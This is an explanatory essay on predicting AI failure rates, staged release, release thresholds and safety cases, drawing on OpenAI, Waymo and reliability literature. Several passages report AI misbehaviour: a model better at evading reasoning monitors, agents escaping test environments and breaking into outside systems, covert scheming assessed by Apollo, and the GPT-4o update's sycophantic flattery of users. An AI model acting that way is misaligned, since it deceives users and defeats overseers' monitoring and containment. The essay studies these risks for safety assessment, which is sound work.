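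Some harms develop over many exchanges, but the simulation generates only one answer per conversation. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. However, it also measured real use by grading single answers, so its comparison could easily miss harm that builds up gradually. Encouragement of emotional reliance was three times as common in real use as forecast. Gradual effects may have contributed, although the study doesn't identify the cause.

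The graders create a similar blind spot. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. For several kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to judge what the model intended. That reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

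### Checks by outsiders and forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI studied its own models, using its own graders and conversations that nobody outside the company can read. In its favour, the paper reports the failed test, the 21-fold miss and a correction that made its method look worse. Press coverage may give a more favourable impression. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the success rates of 92% and 54% for the direction of change, but not the failed test or the 21-fold miss. No independent team appears to have published a replication by December 2026, and a full one would require another developer to use its own private records.

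Outsiders can run a version of the method on public data. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and users who received free access and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

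That is enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to show that a model stays below a specific limit. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the team hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

The age of the data matters most for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in its sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Newer public records of people working with agents would help, but would be harder to publish because they often contain private files and code.

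Researchers can also use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag answers as misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been compared earlier using Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

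This agreement is surprising, since most WildChat conversations are mundane. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall scores may also depend largely on common faults such as false statements and ignored instructions, in which case we can learn little from the agreement about rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models as a judge. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

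## Building trust through staged release and a record in use

A model can pass every test and replay and still fail when people react to its answers, or when it runs on live systems that nobody simulated. Developers therefore often use a staged release, opening a new system to real use in steps and checking the results of each step before taking the next.

### How a release in steps works

The developer's own staff usually use the system first, followed by selected customers who know that it is new. The developer then sends it a small share of ordinary traffic, perhaps 1%, and finally all of it. At every step, someone has to watch for failures and know in advance how many would halt the release. The developer also needs to be able to return users to the old version quickly, which usually means keeping that version running.

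Each group of users exposes different faults. Staff can describe a problem in detail, but programmers at an AI company rarely ask about drug doses for newborns. Selected customers bring real work, though they may be more skilled or more patient than later users. A random 1% of traffic represents ordinary use much better. The old version handles the other 99% at the same time, so the developer can also compare the two versions directly, without the week-to-week changes in usage that complicated OpenAI's forecasts.

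A small stage can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 conversations and would receive a million conversations a day after full release. Two days at 1% of traffic give 20,000 conversations, in which the developer should expect two failures. But the chance that none occurs is (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or 13.5%. If the monitoring detects only half the failures, the chance that it detects none rises to 37%. After full release, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

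A small stage limits the failures that occur after a fault is discovered, but not the number it takes to discover it. If monitoring catches one failure in five, on average five will occur by the first detection, whatever the size of the stage. If the developer then needs a day to confirm the problem and restore the old version, a fault that would cause another 100 failures at full traffic would cause about one at 1% of traffic.

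### What a clean record is worth

If a stage ends without a failure, the chance that the next one will go equally well depends partly on what the developer believed beforehand. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Since the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, the chance that m more will follow is

∫(1 − p)^(n + m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

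with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 20,000 clean conversations, the chance of another 20,000 is about one half. If the next stage is ten times as large, the chance that it will also be clean is only about 9%. A developer who wanted that chance to be 95% could allow only about 1,050 more conversations.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion for running time. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

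Strong prior belief can make up for a short test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In one of their examples, an engineer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. In the simplest version of their model, she would have to believe before the test that the system had an even chance of running 999,000 hours without failure.

Such a belief might come from a developer's earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked in all of n projects, an observer with no other information should give it an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of working in the next. After five successes, that is about 86%. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

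Repairs bring diminishing returns because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. Engineers can gain confidence in the repaired version only by running it, too, for a long time.

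Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, for example that she is 80% sure the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars, which Kalra and Paddock had analysed with classical statistics.

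Suppose the hospital's assessor holds that belief about wrong drug doses and wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The least favourable prior gives an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. About 1,730 clean letters are then enough, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. (The two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing, but the saving is real if the belief is sound.)

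Bishop and colleagues applied the method to staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage of a car's deployment on a cautious estimate of its chance of running without failure for a limited future period. Exposure stays low at first. As safe operation accumulates, the estimate improves and can support a larger stage.

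A belief that a fault may not exist at all helps a great deal here. Suppose an assessor can justify even odds, before release, that a system is free of a certain fault. After n clean uses, the chance of m more is then at least the lowest value, over all p, of

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)^(n + m)] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)^n]

The table compares this with the uniform prior for a large n.

| Size of the next stage compared with the clean record | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure, even odds that the fault doesn't exist |
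|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | at least 97% |
| Equal | 50% | at least 83% |
| Ten times | 9% | at least 60% |

Nobody could defend a 50% chance that a language model never makes a factual error. The argument is more plausible for a specific failure that other software blocks. For example, a bank can stop an agent from making a payment by requiring a code that only the customer has.

### Waymo's release criteria and its record

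Waymo's robotaxis are an unusually well-documented case of an AI system released in steps. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves new driving software. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with the rate for human drivers. Another tests how well the software avoids collisions that other road users provoke, measured against a reference such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Further criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, stranded cars, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Several concern process, such as whether engineers have resolved known risks on time.

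When Waymo releases a software update, its Safety Board can also limit the roads and weather in which the cars may drive, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage among cities and set the pace at which cars receive the update. Staff then check whether the cars perform as predicted, and they can suspend all or part of the service.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding this process is, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets and Waymo combines the twelve results by judgment. They do report that a single event has blocked a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

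The record in use is easier to check. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96%, and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

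Insurance claims, a separate source from police reports, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

Waymo has since extended its own count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had three. Three is so few that, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure is for deaths alone, and Waymo's category also includes serious injuries.

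The human benchmarks in this comparison cover surface streets but not freeways, which Waymo opened to riders in November 2025. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway-patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

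California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state said the new incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other American markets too. It then issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

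An earlier repair may also have failed. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses that had their lights flashing. Federal investigators are now examining whether the software update worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. Littlewood and Strigini warned about repairs like these, because the miles driven before an update are weak evidence that the update works.

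Waymo was more cautious about flooded roads. After one of its cars entered a flooded road in San Antonio, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The restrictions could reduce the risk before Waymo knew how to correct the software.

Staged release partly worked. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the incidents in closed freeway lanes, and both the company and the state could take the cars off the freeways within days. The low injury rate on city streets is also real, but it is an average over many kinds of driving and doesn't show whether the cars will stop for a school bus. Shared software adds a risk that ordinary drivers don't pose. When three Waymo cars drive into a closed lane, a single software fault may be responsible,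 and the rest of the fleet may have it too.

### When a record stops applying

When a system's operating conditions change, engineers have often kept all their old evidence or discarded all of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out a compromise for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000.

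A record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 summer scenarios about as strongly as 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. Further winter driving would add less and less support, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The ratio of roughly eight to one depends on the assumed beliefs, and it applies to unchanged software in conditions that ought to be easier. A language model's record may lose much more of its value when the model itself changes, because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

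Developers also replace language models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the card for GPT-6.2 in November, which left little time to build a long record of either model in use.

The record covers only the tools and users the system has had so far. If the hospital's model has only drafted letters, its record contains no evidence about how reliably it would book appointments. The record also may not apply to another hospital using the same software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that engineers had no way to measure how demanding each site was.

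Giving a model more autonomy can make its record misleading, even when the model, the task and the users stay the same. Suppose the hospital's model gets a dose wrong in one letter in 1,000, and doctors catch 95% of these errors before the letters go out. One letter in 20,000 then reaches a patient with a wrong dose. After a year with so few errors reaching patients, the hospital might decide that checking wastes the doctors' time. If it stopped checking, wrong doses would reach patients 20 times as often. The year's record reflects the model and the doctors working together. To judge the model alone, the hospital should also count the errors the doctors corrected.

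### Trust that users give and trust that a system deserves

People often give AI systems more freedom as they gain experience with them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

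Perhaps these users have sensibly replaced routine approval with more selective supervision, stepping in when something looks wrong. But they might also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks and it makes more mistakes. Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

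The study measures what users allow, so it can't show how often the agent's actions were correct. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product long before their 750th session, leaving a more satisfied group behind. Others may have allowed more because they were tired of clicking a button.

Even a careful user has too little experience to judge rare failures. Suppose Claude Code did something seriously harmful in one session out of 2,000. About 69% of people with 750 sessions would never have seen it, and they could be as confident as if the rate were one in two million. But 10,000 users with 750 sessions each would together have encountered it about 3,750 times. The developer may be able to see that pattern if users report failures or its monitoring detects them.

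Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". As The Decoder notes, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The estimate is good evidence that the model could attempt longer tasks than most users give it, but it gives users little reason to check less, since half of the attempts at such tasks would fail. Whether more freedom is reasonable depends on how easily the user can spot a failure and undo it.

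### Failures that release should not be used to discover

Learning through release works best when each failure does little harm, is noticed and can be undone. For example, when a coding agent breaks a test on a programmer's own computer, the programmer sees the error, restores the old file and reports the problem to the agent's developer, who fixes it for everyone.

Staged release is less suited to serious failures, because even the smallest stage may be too large. If one conversation could give a malicious user decisive help with a weapon, the developer can't allow a few such conversations just to learn how common they are. Developers have to look for these dangers in controlled tests and put safeguards in place before release. A clean trial would also prove little, since 20,000 conversations without such a request are no evidence of how the model would respond to one.

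Some failures leave no clear sign. A doctor who trusts a plausible but wrong dose won't report it, and a user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may rate every conversation highly. Releasing the system to more users won't reveal these failures unless someone measures the harm directly. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users before releasing it, but still had to withdraw it soon afterward.

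Other failures can't be undone for the users they affect, even if the developer learns from them. An agent can't take back a leaked file after someone has copied it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't retrieve every copy.

Harm can also occur before the public has access. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security evaluations. The affected organisations were not trial customers, and a more gradual public release would not have protected them. Before developers begin such tests, and again before they let their own staff use the system, they therefore need working containment, monitoring and a way to stop it.

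## Turning test results into a release decision

A test can show that a system fails in at most one case in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a failure does and how valuable the system is when it works, which the test doesn't measure.

### A threshold from costs and benefits

Whoever decides on a release can make the mistake of releasing a system that does more harm than good, or of holding back one that would have been beneficial overall. A stricter standard makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. More testing can reduce both, but it delays any benefits from the system.

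Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit B and each failure causes a loss L. If the system fails in a share p of its uses, the average gain per use is B − pL, which is positive when

p < B/L

This gives a release threshold, a level of risk above which the system should stay off the market.

For example, a shop might want an AI agent to handle refund requests, which would save it $2 a case. If a failure means a wrong refund that costs $500, the threshold failure rate is 2/500, or 0.4%. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%, well below the threshold. But if a failure exposes a customer's records, at a loss of $50,000, the threshold is 0.004%. The same test results would then be insufficient, because the shop would need about 75,000 trials without a failure.

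If a person checks every case and stops 90% of the failures, the average loss per failure drops to $5,000, and about 7,500 trials without a failure are enough. Checking also costs money, which lowers B.

| Situation | Benefit per case | Average loss per failure | Release threshold | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | $2 | $500 | 0.4% | about 750 |
| Exposed records | $2 | $50,000 | 0.004% | about 75,000 |
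| Exposed records, review stops 90% at no cost | $2 | $5,000 | 0.04% | about 7,500 |
| The same review at $1 a case | $1 | $5,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

The shop also needs evidence that reviewers stop 90% of failures. If it plants 100 failures and the reviewers catch 90, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as about 16%. Allowing for that raises the number of trials needed from 7,500 to about 12,300.

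The two mistakes can differ greatly in cost. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and has run only 3,000 clean trials. If the agent never exposes a record, each day of further testing costs the shop $2,000 in lost savings. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1%, the highest rate compatible with the trials, each day of use exposes one customer's record on average, at a cost of $50,000.

Using a 95% bound also reflects a preference for holding back a good agent over releasing a bad one. A shop that wanted only the best average result would compare B/L with the expected failure rate. With a uniform prior, that rate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, so the wrong-refund case would need about 250 trials instead of the 750 needed for a 95% bound. A 99% bound would need about 1,150. The test data don't determine how strong the preference for caution should be.

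So far the calculation assumes that the shop's clerks never make such mistakes. If they make them at a rate q, the condition becomes p < q + B/L. If clerks get 0.3% of refunds wrong, the threshold for the agent rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, so an agent can be worth using even if it is less reliable than the people it replaces. *Measuring Reliability*, a training card for staff at the UK's Ministry of Defence, instead requires AI systems to be at least as reliable as the people or established methods they replace, and it suggests much higher standards for combat than for training. This requirement makes sense where a failure can kill someone, since few people would accept extra deaths in return for lower costs.

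### What the rule leaves out

L is an average, so a few extreme losses can dominate it. Suppose one wrong refund in 1,000 reveals a weakness that criminals use to steal $5 million, while the others cost $500 each. The average loss is then about $5,500, and the threshold falls from 0.4% to 0.036%. A tester who examined 100 wrong refunds would have a 90% chance of seeing no expensive ones and therefore estimating L at $500.

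The rule fails for the worst outcomes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending human existence, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. B/L would then be zero, and no test could justify a release. They recommend a principle from British safety regulation called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives engineers a workable place to stop, but they still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe before they can call a cost disproportionate.

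The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If the agent exposes records in 0.003% of cases, the average gain is 50 cents a case, so the rule permits its release. But the shop saves $2 a case while its customers lose an average of $1.50. If the shop counted only the $500 it would spend handling a complaint, it would tolerate a failure rate 100 times too high.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to OpenAI, whose agents had interfered with outside systems during training. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI paid for it and the amount stayed well within its means, but he does not extend this to potentially unlimited damage. Compensation can make up for a crashed server, but not for a patient's death from a wrong dose.

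Finally, perhaps nobody knows L very well. If there is a 1% chance that a failed refund exposes records, the average loss is about $1,000 and the threshold is 0.2%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is 0.037%. Two security experts could easily disagree by that much, and a test with no failures can't settle the disagreement because there are none to examine. The shop may therefore know its agent's failure rate more precisely than the maximum rate it should accept.

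### Whether judging evidence requires a value judgement

Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work.

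Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and since a mistake does more harm in some than in others, no single standard of acceptance suits them all. His argument applies well to evaluating language models, because the same model may draft discharge letters in a hospital and product descriptions in a shop. An evaluator who declares the model "reliable" has to guess whose losses matter. Reporting an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, lets the hospital and the shop each decide whether that is low enough.

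Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is the right one. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed, with practical examples, that such judgements enter research long before its conclusion. In one example, from research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to public health.

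Graders of language models face borderline cases too. Suppose that 3,000 test refunds include three clear failures and twelve doubtful ones, such as a correct refund that went out before the customer had confirmed it. The observed failure rate is 0.1% if the grader passes the doubtful cases and 0.5% if the grader fails them, and the shop's threshold of 0.4% is between the two. An evaluator who published only one of these rates would in effect have made the release decision.

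Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if evaluators do more than report a probability. They can publish both counts along with the twelve doubtful cases, and the shop can say before the test which kinds of outcome it counts as failures. Evaluators still make judgements, but the person responsible for the release can then see which of those judgements would change the decision.

A recent OpenAI proposal shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)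 reports that the company considers how far AI should go a question for society.

But OpenAI also proposed how to measure the distance. It favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If society set its limit in perplexity alone, a developer could make a model much more capable without crossing it, so whoever chooses the measure makes part of society's decision about the limit.

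### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objectives state how much risk is acceptable, and someone has to set that threshold outside the safety case before the case can show that a system meets it.

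Many engineers set out the argument in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes. The engineer starts with a main claim and breaks it down until each part can rest directly on evidence. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it will expose customers' records in fewer than 0.004% of cases. The shop could split this into the claims that the agent attempts a disclosure in fewer than 0.04% of cases and that reviewers stop 90% of the attempts. It could then replace the first with an easier claim to check, about how the agent handles 7,500 recorded cases, and attach the test results. At each step, the shop has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

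The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log from live use that contains too many disclosures. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the automatic grader recognised only half of the disclosures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the shop has connected the agent to a new database since it recorded the 7,500 cases, the results may be accurate but not support a claim about the current agent.

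Safety cases for advanced AI mostly use three kinds of argument. One is the inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. This was a natural choice for weaker models, but OpenAI could hardly make it about GPT-6.2 Astra and cyberattacks.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might try to cause harm and claims that sandboxes, monitoring and human review would stop it. Its weak point is that several safeguards may fail for the same reason, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model won't try to cause harm. This argument has become more important as models have become harder to contain, but tests provide weaker evidence for it if the model can recognise them.

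A developer can combine these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI let the research organisation Apollo Research examine whether its models might covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training gave the models no incentive for such subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't bring it out.
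- The models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
- Anyone monitoring the models' reasoning could detect it.

The first three claims support an alignment argument, and the fourth supports a control argument. Any of them could turn out to be false. A single logged attempt would show that the third is false, but finding no logged attempts would be reassuring only if the fourth is true.

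Companies that buy AI systems could write safety cases too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through an imaginary example in which a maker of robots that work beside people wants an AI agent to write some of its code. They examined the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for such a risk, but much of the argument depended on the robot company. For example, switching off a misbehaving agent doesn't affect code already running in robots the company has sold. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, and that developers don't yet supply one.

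### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training

Most of this work concerns the decision to release a model, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had escaped from test environments. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

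According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. Developers should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company.

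OpenAI has since extended the practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has wider access.

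Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice, but he didn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the habit of listing known risks and dealing with them one by one, since a very capable system might cause harm in a way that isn't on the list.

### How a safety case can mislead

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, his report also described a "culture of paper safety", in which people write elaborate arguments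 that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees confirmation bias as a basic flaw of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator who reads their argument may adopt the same outlook instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

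Not everyone thinks confirmation bias is such a serious problem. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if it matters so much, the engineers who certify civilian aircraft don't suffer badly from it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk credible, though they reject some other objections to safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of development. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective either.

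Searching for defeaters partly corrects this bias, as long as the searchers have a reason to find something. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has gone wrong and try to explain why. Employees may still hesitate to delay a product that their colleagues have spent months on.

Another weakness is that a safety case rarely shows how confident its readers should be. Some researchers have proposed calculating a probability for the main claim from the strength of each piece of evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results, because their proponents usually offer only an example with a plausible answer. A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If the main claim depends on ten independent supporting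 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are true.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its designers made during development, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of the argument for its safety. Safety cases for AI have often amounted to a claim that the developer tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. In one published template, a claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by starting during training, though the developer makes many important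 choices before reinforcement learning begins.

AI can now write safety cases too, which worries Barrett and colleagues. A safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but a generated one may be coherent even if nobody at the company understands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, then be tested on whether they can explain the argument, predict the effects of a change, and say what would make them revise the argument. The researchers have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

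### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to make a release decision when its measurements conflicted with the judgment of some of its testers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually open account of what happened.

The update was one in a series meant to change the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It combined several changes that had each looked good when tested separately. One of them added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on its answers. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests.

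The company checked the model in four ways before release:

- Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
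- A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, so that the company could compare their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

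OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

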